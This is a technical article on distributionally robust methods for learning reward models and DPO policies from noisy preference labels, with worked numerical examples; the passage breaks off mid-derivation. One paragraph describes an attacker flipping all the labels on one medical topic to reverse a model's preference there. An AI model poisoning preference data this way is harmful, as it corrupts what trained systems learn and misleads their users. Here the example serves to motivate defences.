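# Distributionally robust optimisation for learning rewards and preferences from noisy labels

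## Learning rewards from comparisons when some labels are wrong

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for fitting a model or making a decision without knowing exactly which probability distribution produced the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the recorded data. DRO instead considers a set of distributions close to the data and fits the model to one of them, usually the one that gives the highest loss. The idea comes from operations research, where the unknown distribution might describe next month's demand for a product. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to records of which of two options somebody preferred.

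Much of modern AI training relies on preference labels. To produce one, an annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these labels and fit a reward model, a function that scores options so that the preferred ones score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Roboticists do much the same with pairs of movements.

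Some labels are wrong because annotators misread, get tired, guess, or answer a slightly different question from the one the developer had in mind. These mistakes carry over to anything trained on the reward model. The harm a wrong label does depends on how the reward is estimated from the comparisons.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most methods start from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on a version of it. If option A has reward r(A) and option B has reward r(B), the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

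P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

To fit the rewards, take the option that the annotator marked as preferred and subtract the other option's reward from its reward. The result is the margin, m. A positive margin means that the model's ranking agrees with the label. Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label:

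l(m) = log(1 + exp(-m)).

The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at zero and 2.13 at a margin of -2. Below zero, it grows almost linearly as the margin falls. The steepness of the loss determines how strongly each comparison influences training. It equals one minus the probability the model gives the recorded label, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of -2. Once a model has learned the general pattern, wrong labels tend to have negative margins, so each one tends to influence training more than a correct label does, even before anyone adds a robust method.

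RLHF needs two stages of training, one for the reward model and one for the language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to fold them into one, and the method goes by the initials DPO. In the second stage of RLHF, developers maximise the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has drifted from a fixed reference model. That problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response y to a prompt x by exp(r(x, y)/beta), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

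r(x, y) = beta log(pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x)) + beta log Z(x),

where pi is the trained model and pi_ref the reference. The constant Z(x) is hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a margin made entirely of log-probabilities:

m = beta log(pi(preferred|x) / pi_ref(preferred|x)) - beta log(pi(other|x) / pi_ref(other|x)).

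DPO uses the language model as its own reward model and puts this margin into the same loss l(m), so a wrong label enters training as before. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the odds of the preferred response against the other to rise by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference model. Spread over a response of 200 word-pieces, that is only roughly 5% for each.

In a simpler case, the reward is linear, r = theta · phi, where phi is a list of known features of the response and theta is a list of weights to learn. The margin is then theta · (phi(preferred) - phi(other)), and the log loss becomes that of ordinary logistic regression on the difference in features, which connects the problem to an older literature. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed this case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, taking phi from a pre-trained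 language model with its last layer removed. They showed that, in the directions that the compared pairs cover, the error in theta shrinks like the square root of d/n for d features and n comparisons.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, fits a reward in exactly this way. Its reward model is a logistic regression on about a dozen feature differences, with an intercept because one response in every pair had access to the user's memories. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people it had not seen in training. Results on logistic regression with wrong labels, or with an ambiguity set around the data, apply directly to a reward of this form. They can still serve as a guide for a large network whose features also change during training, but they are not proven for that case.

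### How labels go wrong

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) separates pointwise noise, meaning poor or incoherent responses in the data, from pairwise noise, meaning preference labels that rank two responses the wrong way round. Labels can be reversed in several ways, and a method that copes with one may do badly with another.

Some apparent errors come from near-ties. If 55 people in 100 would choose A, then 45 labels in 100 will favour B, and the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives an idea of how common such labels are. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly"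 better. The sample is tiny and the difference could be chance, but its direction is what one would expect if near-ties cause some of the reversals.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models this sort of noise with a single number that divides every reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. The larger the number, the less the labels depend on real differences in reward.

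Uniform flips are a different matter. Here a true preference exists, and something reverses the recorded label with the same probability on every pair, regardless of how close the two options are. Call that probability the flip rate, epsilon. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build their method on this assumption. If the true probability of preferring A is p, a label for A can arise in two ways: the person preferred A and the label survived, or the person preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two gives

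(1 - epsilon)p + epsilon(1 - p) = (1 - 2 epsilon)p + epsilon.

If the true probability of preferring option A is 0.9, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers it to 0.74 in the labels. A still comes out ahead, but the reward gap that fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At a flip rate of 0.5, every preference becomes 0.5 and the labels carry no information. At 0.6, the preference for A becomes 0.42, which reverses the order. Ordinary training on such data would favour the worse option, and more data would make that result more certain.

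Chowdhury and colleagues rule out the last case by assuming a flip rate below one half. They need this assumption because nobody can tell from the labels alone whether it holds. A population with a true preference of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2 produces the same distribution of labels as one with a true preference of 0.1 and a flip rate of 0.8. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a small set of carefully checked pairs.

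A flip rate of 0.2 is consistent with the overall repeat rate of 0.68 in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If everyone held a settled preference and each answer flipped independently with probability 0.2, two answers to the same question would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. However, near-ties alone could produce the same figure, so it does not show that the flips were uniform.

Near-ties and flips can be hard to tell apart on a single pair. Doubling the noise scale in Aouad and colleagues' formula turns a 0.9 preference into 0.75, almost the same as the 0.74 from flipping. The difference is larger on easy pairs, where a preference of 0.999 becomes 0.97 under the doubled noise scale and 0.80 under flipping. Flipping mislabels obvious comparisons as often as close ones, and a wrong label on an obvious comparison tends to produce a very large loss.

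Real errors are rarely this uniform, and many depend on who is judging and what they are judging. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to distinguish answers given without any opinion because the form required one, opinions formed on the spot from whatever the wording or layout made salient, and artefacts of the questionnaire. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. The annotators rated single items rather than comparing them, so this figure does not estimate a flip rate, but it does suggest that inconsistency leans in particular directions, which a single epsilon cannot describe.

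Language models used as judges also have biases. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed with one another on close to 80% of 300 sampled pairs, while language models agreed with one another on more than 90%. The highest agreement between a model and a person was 90.33%. High agreement is encouraging only if the models do not make the same mistakes. They apparently did on the memory comparisons, where the automatic judges chose the personalised response far more often than the users did, and a language model judging directly matched the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

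A label that most annotators disagree with may still be correct. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets, excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things on which reasonable people differ, such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. A common approach is to keep only the majority vote, which treats a three-to-one split as unanimous. Even when Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual label, the models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed about.

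The hardest case is deliberate corruption, where somebody picks which labels to reverse. Reversing 50 of 1,000 comparisons at random gives a flip rate of 0.05, which turns a 0.9 preference into 0.86. An attacker who instead reverses the only 50 comparisons about one medical topic turns a 0.9 preference on that topic into 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Statisticians have long studied this kind of damage, which they call contamination. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it from Peter Huber's model of the 1960s, which mixes the true distribution with an arbitrary one, to recent versions in which an arbitrary distribution replaces a fraction of the observed data points.

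### Distributions near the data

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters theta that minimise the expected loss under the recorded data. DRO puts a second optimisation inside the first:

minimise over theta the maximum over Q in U(rho) of E_Q[l(m)].

Here E_Q is the expected value when the data follow the distribution Q, and the ambiguity set U(rho) is the set of distributions the method takes into account. The radius rho sets how far these distributions can be from the recorded data. One can read the formula as a game in which the modeller picks theta and an opponent, having seen theta, picks the distribution that is worst for that theta. Kuhn and colleagues call the opponent's half "nature's subproblem".

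If the radius is zero, the opponent can only use the training distribution, and DRO is ordinary training. If the set is large enough to contain every distribution on the possible outcomes, the opponent puts all the probability on the worst outcome, and DRO becomes robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities. Useful settings lie between these extremes, and choosing the radius is much of the practical difficulty.

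The earliest sets used summary figures called moments, such as the mean and variance. Most histories of DRO start with Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many newspapers a seller should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. In 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye allowed for errors in the mean and covariance, and showed how to size the set so that it contains the true distribution with a chosen level of confidence. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so even when data are plentiful, a moment set still includes distributions that the data clearly rule out.

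During the 2010s researchers turned to sets centred on the recorded data, which shrink to that data as the radius falls to zero. They measured distance in two main ways. A divergence set, measured by KL, chi-squared or a similar quantity, can only reweight recorded examples. It can count one comparison double and another hardly at all, but it cannot include a label that nobody recorded. A Wasserstein set can move examples or change their labels, as long as the total change, which is the amount of data moved times the distance it moves, stays within the radius. For preferences, researchers must choose how to measure the distance between two responses and how much distance to assign to reversing a label. If the distance assigned to a reversal is small enough for the radius, the set includes versions of the data in which some annotators answered the other way. A narrower variant holds the responses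 fixed and lets only the labels change.

### Four comparisons

Suppose a partly trained reward model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 on four comparisons. The other figures in the table follow from these losses.

| Comparison | Current loss | Probability of recorded label | Margin | Loss with label reversed | Weight in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0.25 |
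| 2 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.51 | 1.71 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.14 | -1.85 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The mean loss is 0.65. The comparisons have equal weights, but the fourth accounts for about 62% of the total gradient magnitude with respect to the margins because the model assigns its label a probability of only 0.14.

The annotator may have clicked the wrong button, or she may have wanted a short answer, as a minority of users do, while the other three annotators preferred long ones. The losses are identical in either case, and a developer cannot tell from the table which explanation is right.

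Robust methods differ on two points in how they treat this comparison. The first is what they allow to change. If only the weights can change, the fourth label stays as recorded and the method sets how much it counts. If the labels can change, the method might reverse the fourth, giving it a loss of 0.15, but it might also reverse the first, raising its loss to 2.35.

The developer must also choose whether to assume the worst or the best. The worst-case form shifts weight towards the fourth comparison, which suits a developer who fears neglecting a minority. The best-case form minimises the smallest expected loss over the ambiguity set, so it shifts weight away from that comparison, which suits a developer who fears misclicks. Papers do not always make clear which form they use. Wu and colleagues describe their KL-based method as optimising against "worst-case pairwise scenarios", but their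 formula maximises the log-likelihood over the ambiguity set, which is the same as minimising the log loss. Their method would therefore give the fourth comparison less than a quarter of the weight, whereas a worst-case method with the same KL set would give it more.

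## Training against the worst reweighting of the data

Some researchers give extra weight to the comparisons that a model gets most wrong, which may seem a strange response to noisy labels. They do this because they worry that the people who use a system will differ from the people who labelled its training data. A rule that suits most annotators can serve some users badly, and a good average loss hides this.

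In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point to speech recognisers that do poorly on minority accents and face recognition that works better for some races and ages than for others. They argue that when methods optimise the average, "high average performance comes at the expense of low performance on minority subpopulations".

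In preference data, a minority's correct labels can look like noise to a model fitted to the majority. Suppose that 90 of 100 annotators want long answers and 10 want short ones, and that the reward model cannot distinguish the two groups. Ordinary training gives the long answer a reward margin of 2.20, so each majority label has a loss of 0.11 and each minority label a loss of 2.30. The losses would be the same if all 100 annotators wanted long answers and 10 of them misclicked. A method that discards suspicious labels would therefore discard the minority's correct ones.

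The harm can grow over time when developers keep retraining a system on data from its own users. People who get poor results leave, so the next training set contains fewer of them and the next model serves them worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of ordinary training one group had almost disappeared, while worst-case training kept both groups.

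Hashimoto and colleagues also asked 1,000 people to copy out tweets, some in African-American English and some in standard American English, with the help of autocomplete systems. In a simulation of repeated retraining based on their answers, the worst-case method raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. The share willing to keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85, while results for the majority were slightly worse.

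Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) make the same case for language models in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They warn that a model trained on one fixed dataset can fail badly when its users' preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the data.

This protection can raise average loss when the test data follow the same rule as the training data. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on 100 simulated points, with one label in ten reversed, and then gradually rotated the true rule away from the one that produced the training data. With no rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss. As the rotation grew, the ranking reversed, and the most robust setting did best under large rotations.

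### Deriving the KL worst case

The simplest version to work out replaces the fixed radius with a penalty. Take n comparisons with losses l_1 to l_n. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 1/n. The worst-case form picks new weights q_1 to q_n that make the expected loss as large as possible, but pays for moving away from equal weights:

maximise over q: sum of q_i l_i - tau × sum of q_i log(n q_i).

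The second sum is the KL divergence from equal weights to q. The number tau, called the temperature, sets the price of divergence. The weights must also add up to one, which brings in a multiplier mu. Setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero gives

l_i - tau (log(n q_i) + 1) - mu = 0,

so log(n q_i) equals l_i/tau plus a constant that is the same for every comparison. The weights are therefore proportional to exp(l_i/tau), and dividing by their total makes them add up to one. Putting them back into the objective cancels the expected loss and leaves

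tau × log( average of exp(l_i/tau) ).

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to minimise this quantity. Its gradient is the average of the individual gradients, weighted by q_i, so a developer can use ordinary training software and change only each comparison's weight.

For the four comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.67. The expected loss under these weights is 1.40 and the penalty is 0.39, so the objective is about 1.02, compared with 0.65 in ordinary training. The fourth comparison's share of the total gradient magnitude rises from 62% to 90%.

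The effect on the 90 annotators who want long answers and the 10 who want short ones is also easy to calculate. Ordinary training sets the margin to log(90/10). The KL worst case sets it to

tau/(1 + tau) × log(90/10).

With tau at 1, this halves the margin to 1.10, and the model's probability that a person prefers the long answer falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The loss on each minority label drops from 2.30 to 1.39, and the loss on each majority label rises from 0.11 to 0.29. The method moves the model's predictions towards 0.5 on questions where people disagree, but it never reverses the majority's preference, however low the temperature.

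### Temperature and radius

The original problem fixed a radius rho and had no penalty. The two forms are closely linked. As Kuhn and colleagues set out, the largest expected loss within a KL radius of rho equals the smallest value, over all temperatures, of

tau × rho + tau × log( average of exp(l_i/tau) ).

The best temperature is normally the one at which the divergence of the weights is exactly rho. Lowering the temperature always increases this divergence unless all the losses are equal, as *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows by differentiating it, so each radius corresponds to a single temperature. The four comparisons give these values:

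| Temperature | Weight on the fourth comparison | Expected loss under the new weights | KL divergence from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.86 | 1.03 |

*Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) proves that a distribution on the recorded examples can diverge from the data by at most the log of one over the smallest weight. For n equally weighted comparisons, that limit is log n, or 1.39 when n is 4. At that radius, the worst case puts all its weight on the example with the largest loss.

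With a fixed temperature, the weights become more equal as the losses get closer together during training, so the effective radius shrinks. But with a fixed radius, the method has to keep weighting some comparisons more heavily even when their losses hardly differ.

The radius should depend on what the developer wants protection from. Duchi and Namkoong note that it should shrink in proportion to 1/n if the only worry is that the sample is small, but stay fixed if the worry is a different population, because more data from the old one will not help. They have no general rule for its size. Instead, they suggest dividing the held-out data into dissimilar groups and choosing the radius that gives the lowest loss on the worst group. Where a small sample from a poorly served group is available, they suggest tuning on that.

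### Worst shares and worst groups

Other ambiguity sets follow the same pattern with a different rule for the weights. Conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share alpha of the data. It limits each example to 1/alpha times its ordinary weight. In the four comparisons, the worst half has an average loss of 1.15 and the worst quarter is the fourth comparison alone, with a loss of 2.0. Duchi and Namkoong write the measure as

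minimum over eta of: eta + (1/alpha) × average of max(l_i - eta, 0).

Only examples whose loss exceeds the threshold eta count towards the objective. The main reason given for recommending this kind of objective is that it covers every subgroup that makes up at least a share alpha of the population, without anyone needing to know who belongs to it.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a chi-squared set, which also gives no weight to losses below a threshold but gives larger losses above it more weight. They set the radius to (1/alpha - 1)², where alpha is the share of the smallest group they want to protect. A group of 20% requires a radius of 16 and a group of 10% requires 81, so protecting small groups means allowing very uneven weights.

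Sets like these include reweightings that may not correspond to any real group. The worst quarter of a dataset might be a real community or a collection of unrelated hard cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn that general divergence sets can produce overly pessimistic models for this reason. In their alternative, group DRO, the developer names the groups in advance and the set contains every mixture of them. Since the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, the objective is the highest average loss of any group. If the first two of the four comparisons come from one group and the last two from another, the groups have average losses of 0.15 and 1.15, and training concentrates on the second.

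Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO can fail to improve on ordinary training in large networks. They trained classifiers to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly and scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. When every training loss is close to zero, no group has a high loss for group DRO to reduce. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 86.7% on the worst group and ordinary training 37.8%. A language model that can memorise its preference data may need similar regularisation.

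*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to DPO. The method adds a group description, such as the annotator's country, to each prompt and keeps a running weight for every group. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison, scales its loss for group size, multiplies the group's weight by the exponential of the scaled loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model with the new weight. Groups with a history of high losses therefore get more weight. For convex losses, the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps.

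Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of their method with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a language model with 2 billion parameters. They treated each country's most common answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative as the other. The robust version reduced the loss on the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. Using the most common answer removes much of the noise in individual answers. The researchers acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance.

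Named groups can also hide changes within each group. *TPO* (2026) therefore uses three nested sets, which allow separate changes in the mix of groups, the prompts within each group and the preferences for each prompt.

### KLDPO and WDPO

Xu and colleagues developed two worst-case versions of DPO, KLDPO, which uses a KL set, and WDPO, which uses a Wasserstein set. Solving either one exactly requires finding the worst distribution again every time the model changes, and the developer has no samples from that distribution. Both methods therefore replace the exact problem with one that takes less computation.

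KLDPO repeats three steps. It computes the DPO loss of each comparison, gives each one a weight proportional to

exp((l_i - average loss)/tau),

and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Subtracting the average makes no difference once the weights add up to one. The main simplification is that the developer picks tau directly, while the exact method would solve for it from the radius at every step. Training starts with the model equal to its reference, so every loss is 0.69 and every weight is the same. The weights spread out as the model begins to fit some comparisons better than others.

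In their experiments on large models, Xu and colleagues set tau to low temperatures, between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.1, a difference in loss of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 2.7, and at 0.005 it multiplies it by nearly 500 million. Even a tau of 0.1 would put virtually all the weight on the fourth of the four comparisons. How extreme the reweighting is in practice depends on how far apart the losses are as well as on the temperature.

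Another adaptation of the idea, besides fixing tau, appears in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), which applies the same exponential weights to spans of text within responses. A passage with a high loss can then count for more than the rest of its answer.

WDPO takes a different route. Its exact set could change prompts, responses or labels, and searching over all such changes for a language model is impractical. Xu and colleagues instead add a penalty to the DPO loss:

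average loss + rho_0 × square root of the average squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the data.

The penalty is large where a small change in the input greatly changes the loss. It approximates the exact objective when the radius shrinks as the dataset grows, under a theorem about Wasserstein sets. The algorithm needs gradients with respect to the data as well as the parameters. Because computing both is more demanding, Xu and colleagues tested only KLDPO on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. Both methods generally beat DPO in their tests with changed preferences.

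### Total variation for reward models and DPO

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) covers reward modelling, the policy training that follows it, and DPO. It measures the distance between two distributions by total variation, the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. For each small batch of comparisons, the algorithm finds the worst weights within the radius and uses them to average the gradients.

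The worst-case weights move a probability of rho from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest loss. In a batch of 100 with a radius rho of 0.2, the 20 lowest-loss comparisons get zero weight and the highest-loss one gets 21 times its ordinary weight. For the four comparisons, the same radius gives weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45.

For policy training, these methods give more weight to prompts on which the model currently earns the least reward after the KL penalty, with the stated aim of coping with new kinds of prompt. In reward modelling and DPO, though, the weight applies to the whole recorded comparison, including its label, so a mislabelled pair on a familiar topic can gain weight as easily as a correctly labelled pair on a rare one.

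They trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one response is known to be better. Average accuracy was 72.3% with ordinary training, 72.9% at a radius of 0.2, 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1.0, where only the hardest comparison in each batch counts. The gain at 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors. At that radius, accuracy on reasoning questions improved more clearly, from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Results also varied widely between runs at radii above 0.2.

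DPO tolerated much larger radii. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data rose from 60.9% to 64.5% as the radius increased from zero to 1.0. On MT Bench, one of two outside tests, accuracy peaked at 64.4% with a radius of 0.4, up from 61.1%. A worst-case method should ordinarily lose a little accuracy on its training distribution, so protection against new prompts cannot fully explain these gains.

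Mandal and colleagues prove that, with a linear reward, their algorithm gets within e of the best robust loss in on the order of 1/e² steps. The batch size must also be of order 1/e², up to a log factor, because a small batch often misses the rare comparisons that matter most and so understates the worst case. For nonlinear rewards, the algorithm only reaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which may not be the best solution. They do not establish why reasoning benefits most or which measure of distance would suit text.

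### How quickly the estimates improve with data

For plain DPO, the error in the estimated parameters shrinks like n^(-1/2). For both KLDPO and WDPO, Xu and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks like n^(-1/4). Halving the bound takes four times as much data with plain DPO and sixteen times as much with the robust versions.

These results assume log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of known features, up to a constant for each prompt. They also assume that, under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the feature differences between paired responses vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction. This coverage assumption limits the radius of the set, because a distribution concentrated on a handful of comparisons cannot cover a large number of features.

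The slower rate comes from the method of proof. For plain DPO, the gradient at the true parameters is an average of independent terms with mean zero, so Xu and colleagues can bound it directly. This argument fails in the robust problem because the worst distribution depends on the parameters and the data. They instead show that the robust loss measured on the data is within about n^(-1/2) of its true value. Since the loss curves upwards around its minimum, the squared error in the parameters is at most about the same size, so the error itself is at most about n^(-1/4).

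Xu and colleagues left open whether a better proof could remove the slower rate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) reports a squared error of order d/n, where d is the number of parameters, for a related robust method that replaces the DPO loss with a regression. That matches the ordinary rate and suggests that robustness need not slow learning so much. However, Duchi and Namkoong prove that no estimator can reach the usual rate for the robust loss when the set is defined by a divergence that penalises very large weights too weakly.

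The KLDPO bound also contains the exponential of the ratio of the largest possible loss to the lowest temperature. With a largest loss of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very loose at the temperatures Xu and colleagues used. The bound applies to the exact robust objective, while the algorithm uses an approximation. It also limits only the distance to the best robust parameters, which can differ from the true preference parameters however much data there is.

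### Every recorded label counts

Reweighting cannot correct a wrong label. If the annotator in the fourth comparison clicked the wrong button, KLDPO still treats her answer as a preference a future user might have, and gives it the most weight. Similarly, moving the margin from 2.20 to 1.10 serves people who like short answers better if the 10 labels in favour of short answers came from them. But if those labels are misclicks, the true preference for long answers is stronger than the labels indicate, and the method has moved the margin in the wrong direction.

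The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong preference labels as a limitation of robust DPO. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that corrupted examples with high losses can easily resemble a minority. Group methods are less affected by isolated mistakes because they average the loss over each group, but they do not protect against errors when most labels in a small group are wrong.

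These methods also treat different kinds of uncertainty alike. A developer knows which prompt and which two responses the annotator saw, and may doubt only the annotator's choice. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses an ambiguity set that keeps each pair of responses as recorded and varies only the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

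## Training against the worst labels for the same comparisons

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that its method, DPO-PRO, should vary only the preferences, because collecting more data is unlikely to remove doubts about them. Developers do become surer of the prompts and responses as the data grows, because they draw the prompts from a pool they have chosen and generate the responses with a model they control.

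If the ambiguity set covers whole comparisons, the opponent can put weight on rare prompts and responses, and training then gives up performance on common ones to do better on these. The inner problem also becomes hard to solve exactly, as with KLDPO and WDPO. An earlier version of the work, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), adds that labels are especially doubtful when goals are vague and datasets are small. For example, people can easily disagree about which policy best follows an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals".

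The argument is stronger against Wasserstein sets than against divergence sets, which can only give more weight to prompts already in the data. The claim about more data also needs qualifying, because random slips average out over many similar comparisons but a bias shared by all the judges does not.

*TPO* follows the argument only in part. It also leaves the recorded pairs of responses unchanged, but it keeps its separate sets for prompts and groups. A method that varies only the labels cannot prepare a model for a topic that becomes more common after training, because every comparison keeps its original weight. The wider protection weakens the statistical guarantee, since the bound on *TPO*'s parameter error depends on the size n of the smallest group and shrinks like n^(-1/4).

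### Putting a price on reversing a label

The idea of letting an opponent change labels is older than DPO. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, put a Wasserstein set around ordinary classification data, in which each example has a list of features x and a label y of +1 or -1. They defined the distance between two examples as

||x - x'|| + kappa × |y - y'|/2.

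The size of a change to an example is the distance its features move, plus kappa if its label is reversed. The opponent can make changes with an average size of at most rho per example.

The result carries over directly to linear rewards. For each comparison, x is the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the other, y is +1, and the margin is m = theta · x. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved that the worst-case problem is equivalent to a convex program, which standard software can solve:

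minimise over theta, lambda and s_1 to s_n: lambda × rho + average of s_i

subject to

l(m_i) ≤ s_i for every comparison,

l(-m_i) - lambda × kappa ≤ s_i for every comparison,

||theta||* ≤ lambda.

The number s_i is the loss that the program assigns to comparison i, and lambda is the penalty per unit of the opponent's budget. The first constraint requires s_i to be at least the loss on the recorded label. The second requires s_i to be at least l(-m_i) - lambda * kappa, where l(-m_i) is the loss if the opponent reverses the label and lambda * kappa is the penalty for the kappa units of budget that the reversal uses.

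The third constraint deals with changes to the features. Here ||theta||* is the dual norm, which is the length of theta if the distance between features is Euclidean. Moving the features by one unit changes the margin by at most ||theta||*, and the log loss never changes faster than the margin. If lambda were less than ||theta||*, the opponent could increase its gain without limit by moving the features further.

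The first two constraints combine neatly because l(-m) is always equal to l(m) + m. The charge for each comparison is therefore

l(m_i) + max(0, m_i - lambda × kappa).

If lambda × kappa is 1, the four comparisons, with ordinary losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, have robust losses of 1.35, 0.71, 0.35 and 2.0. The loss increases most for the label to which the model assigns the highest probability.

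Kappa, the weight given to reversing a label, expresses how far the developer trusts the labels. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019), which offers a faster way to solve the program, describes kappa as the reliability of the label measurements. If kappa is infinite, the second constraint drops out and the program becomes logistic regression with a penalty of rho × ||theta||*. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that this common form of regularisation amounts to assuming that the labels contain no errors, which they consider untenable in most applications. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, extended the result to many other loss functions.

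A finite kappa can also be too large for label reversals to affect training. Reversing a label raises the loss by m_i and uses kappa units of budget, while moving features can raise it by up to ||theta||* per unit. Since m_i is at most ||theta||* times the size of the feature difference, reversal is the better use of the budget only when that difference is larger than kappa. If kappa is above the largest feature difference in the data, the result is ordinary regularisation again.

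The method's guarantee concerns small samples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show how large the radius must be for the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. With n features, that radius eventually shrinks in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power -1/n, so with 12 features, halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. The later paper cites work showing that a radius proportional to one over the square root of the sample size is best in the long run, even though the set is then too small to contain the true distribution reliably. Neither rule works when annotators keep reversing one label in ten or when the population changes, because both rules shrink the radius as data is added, and in these cases it has to stay large.

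### Limiting the chance of a reversal

A simpler set leaves the features alone and gives every comparison the same limit. The opponent may reverse each recorded label with a probability p of at most rho. The expected loss on one comparison is then

(1 - p) × l(m) + p × l(-m) = l(m) + p × (l(-m) - l(m)).

The difference in brackets is

log(1 + exp(m)) - log(1 + exp(-m)) = log(exp(m)) = m,

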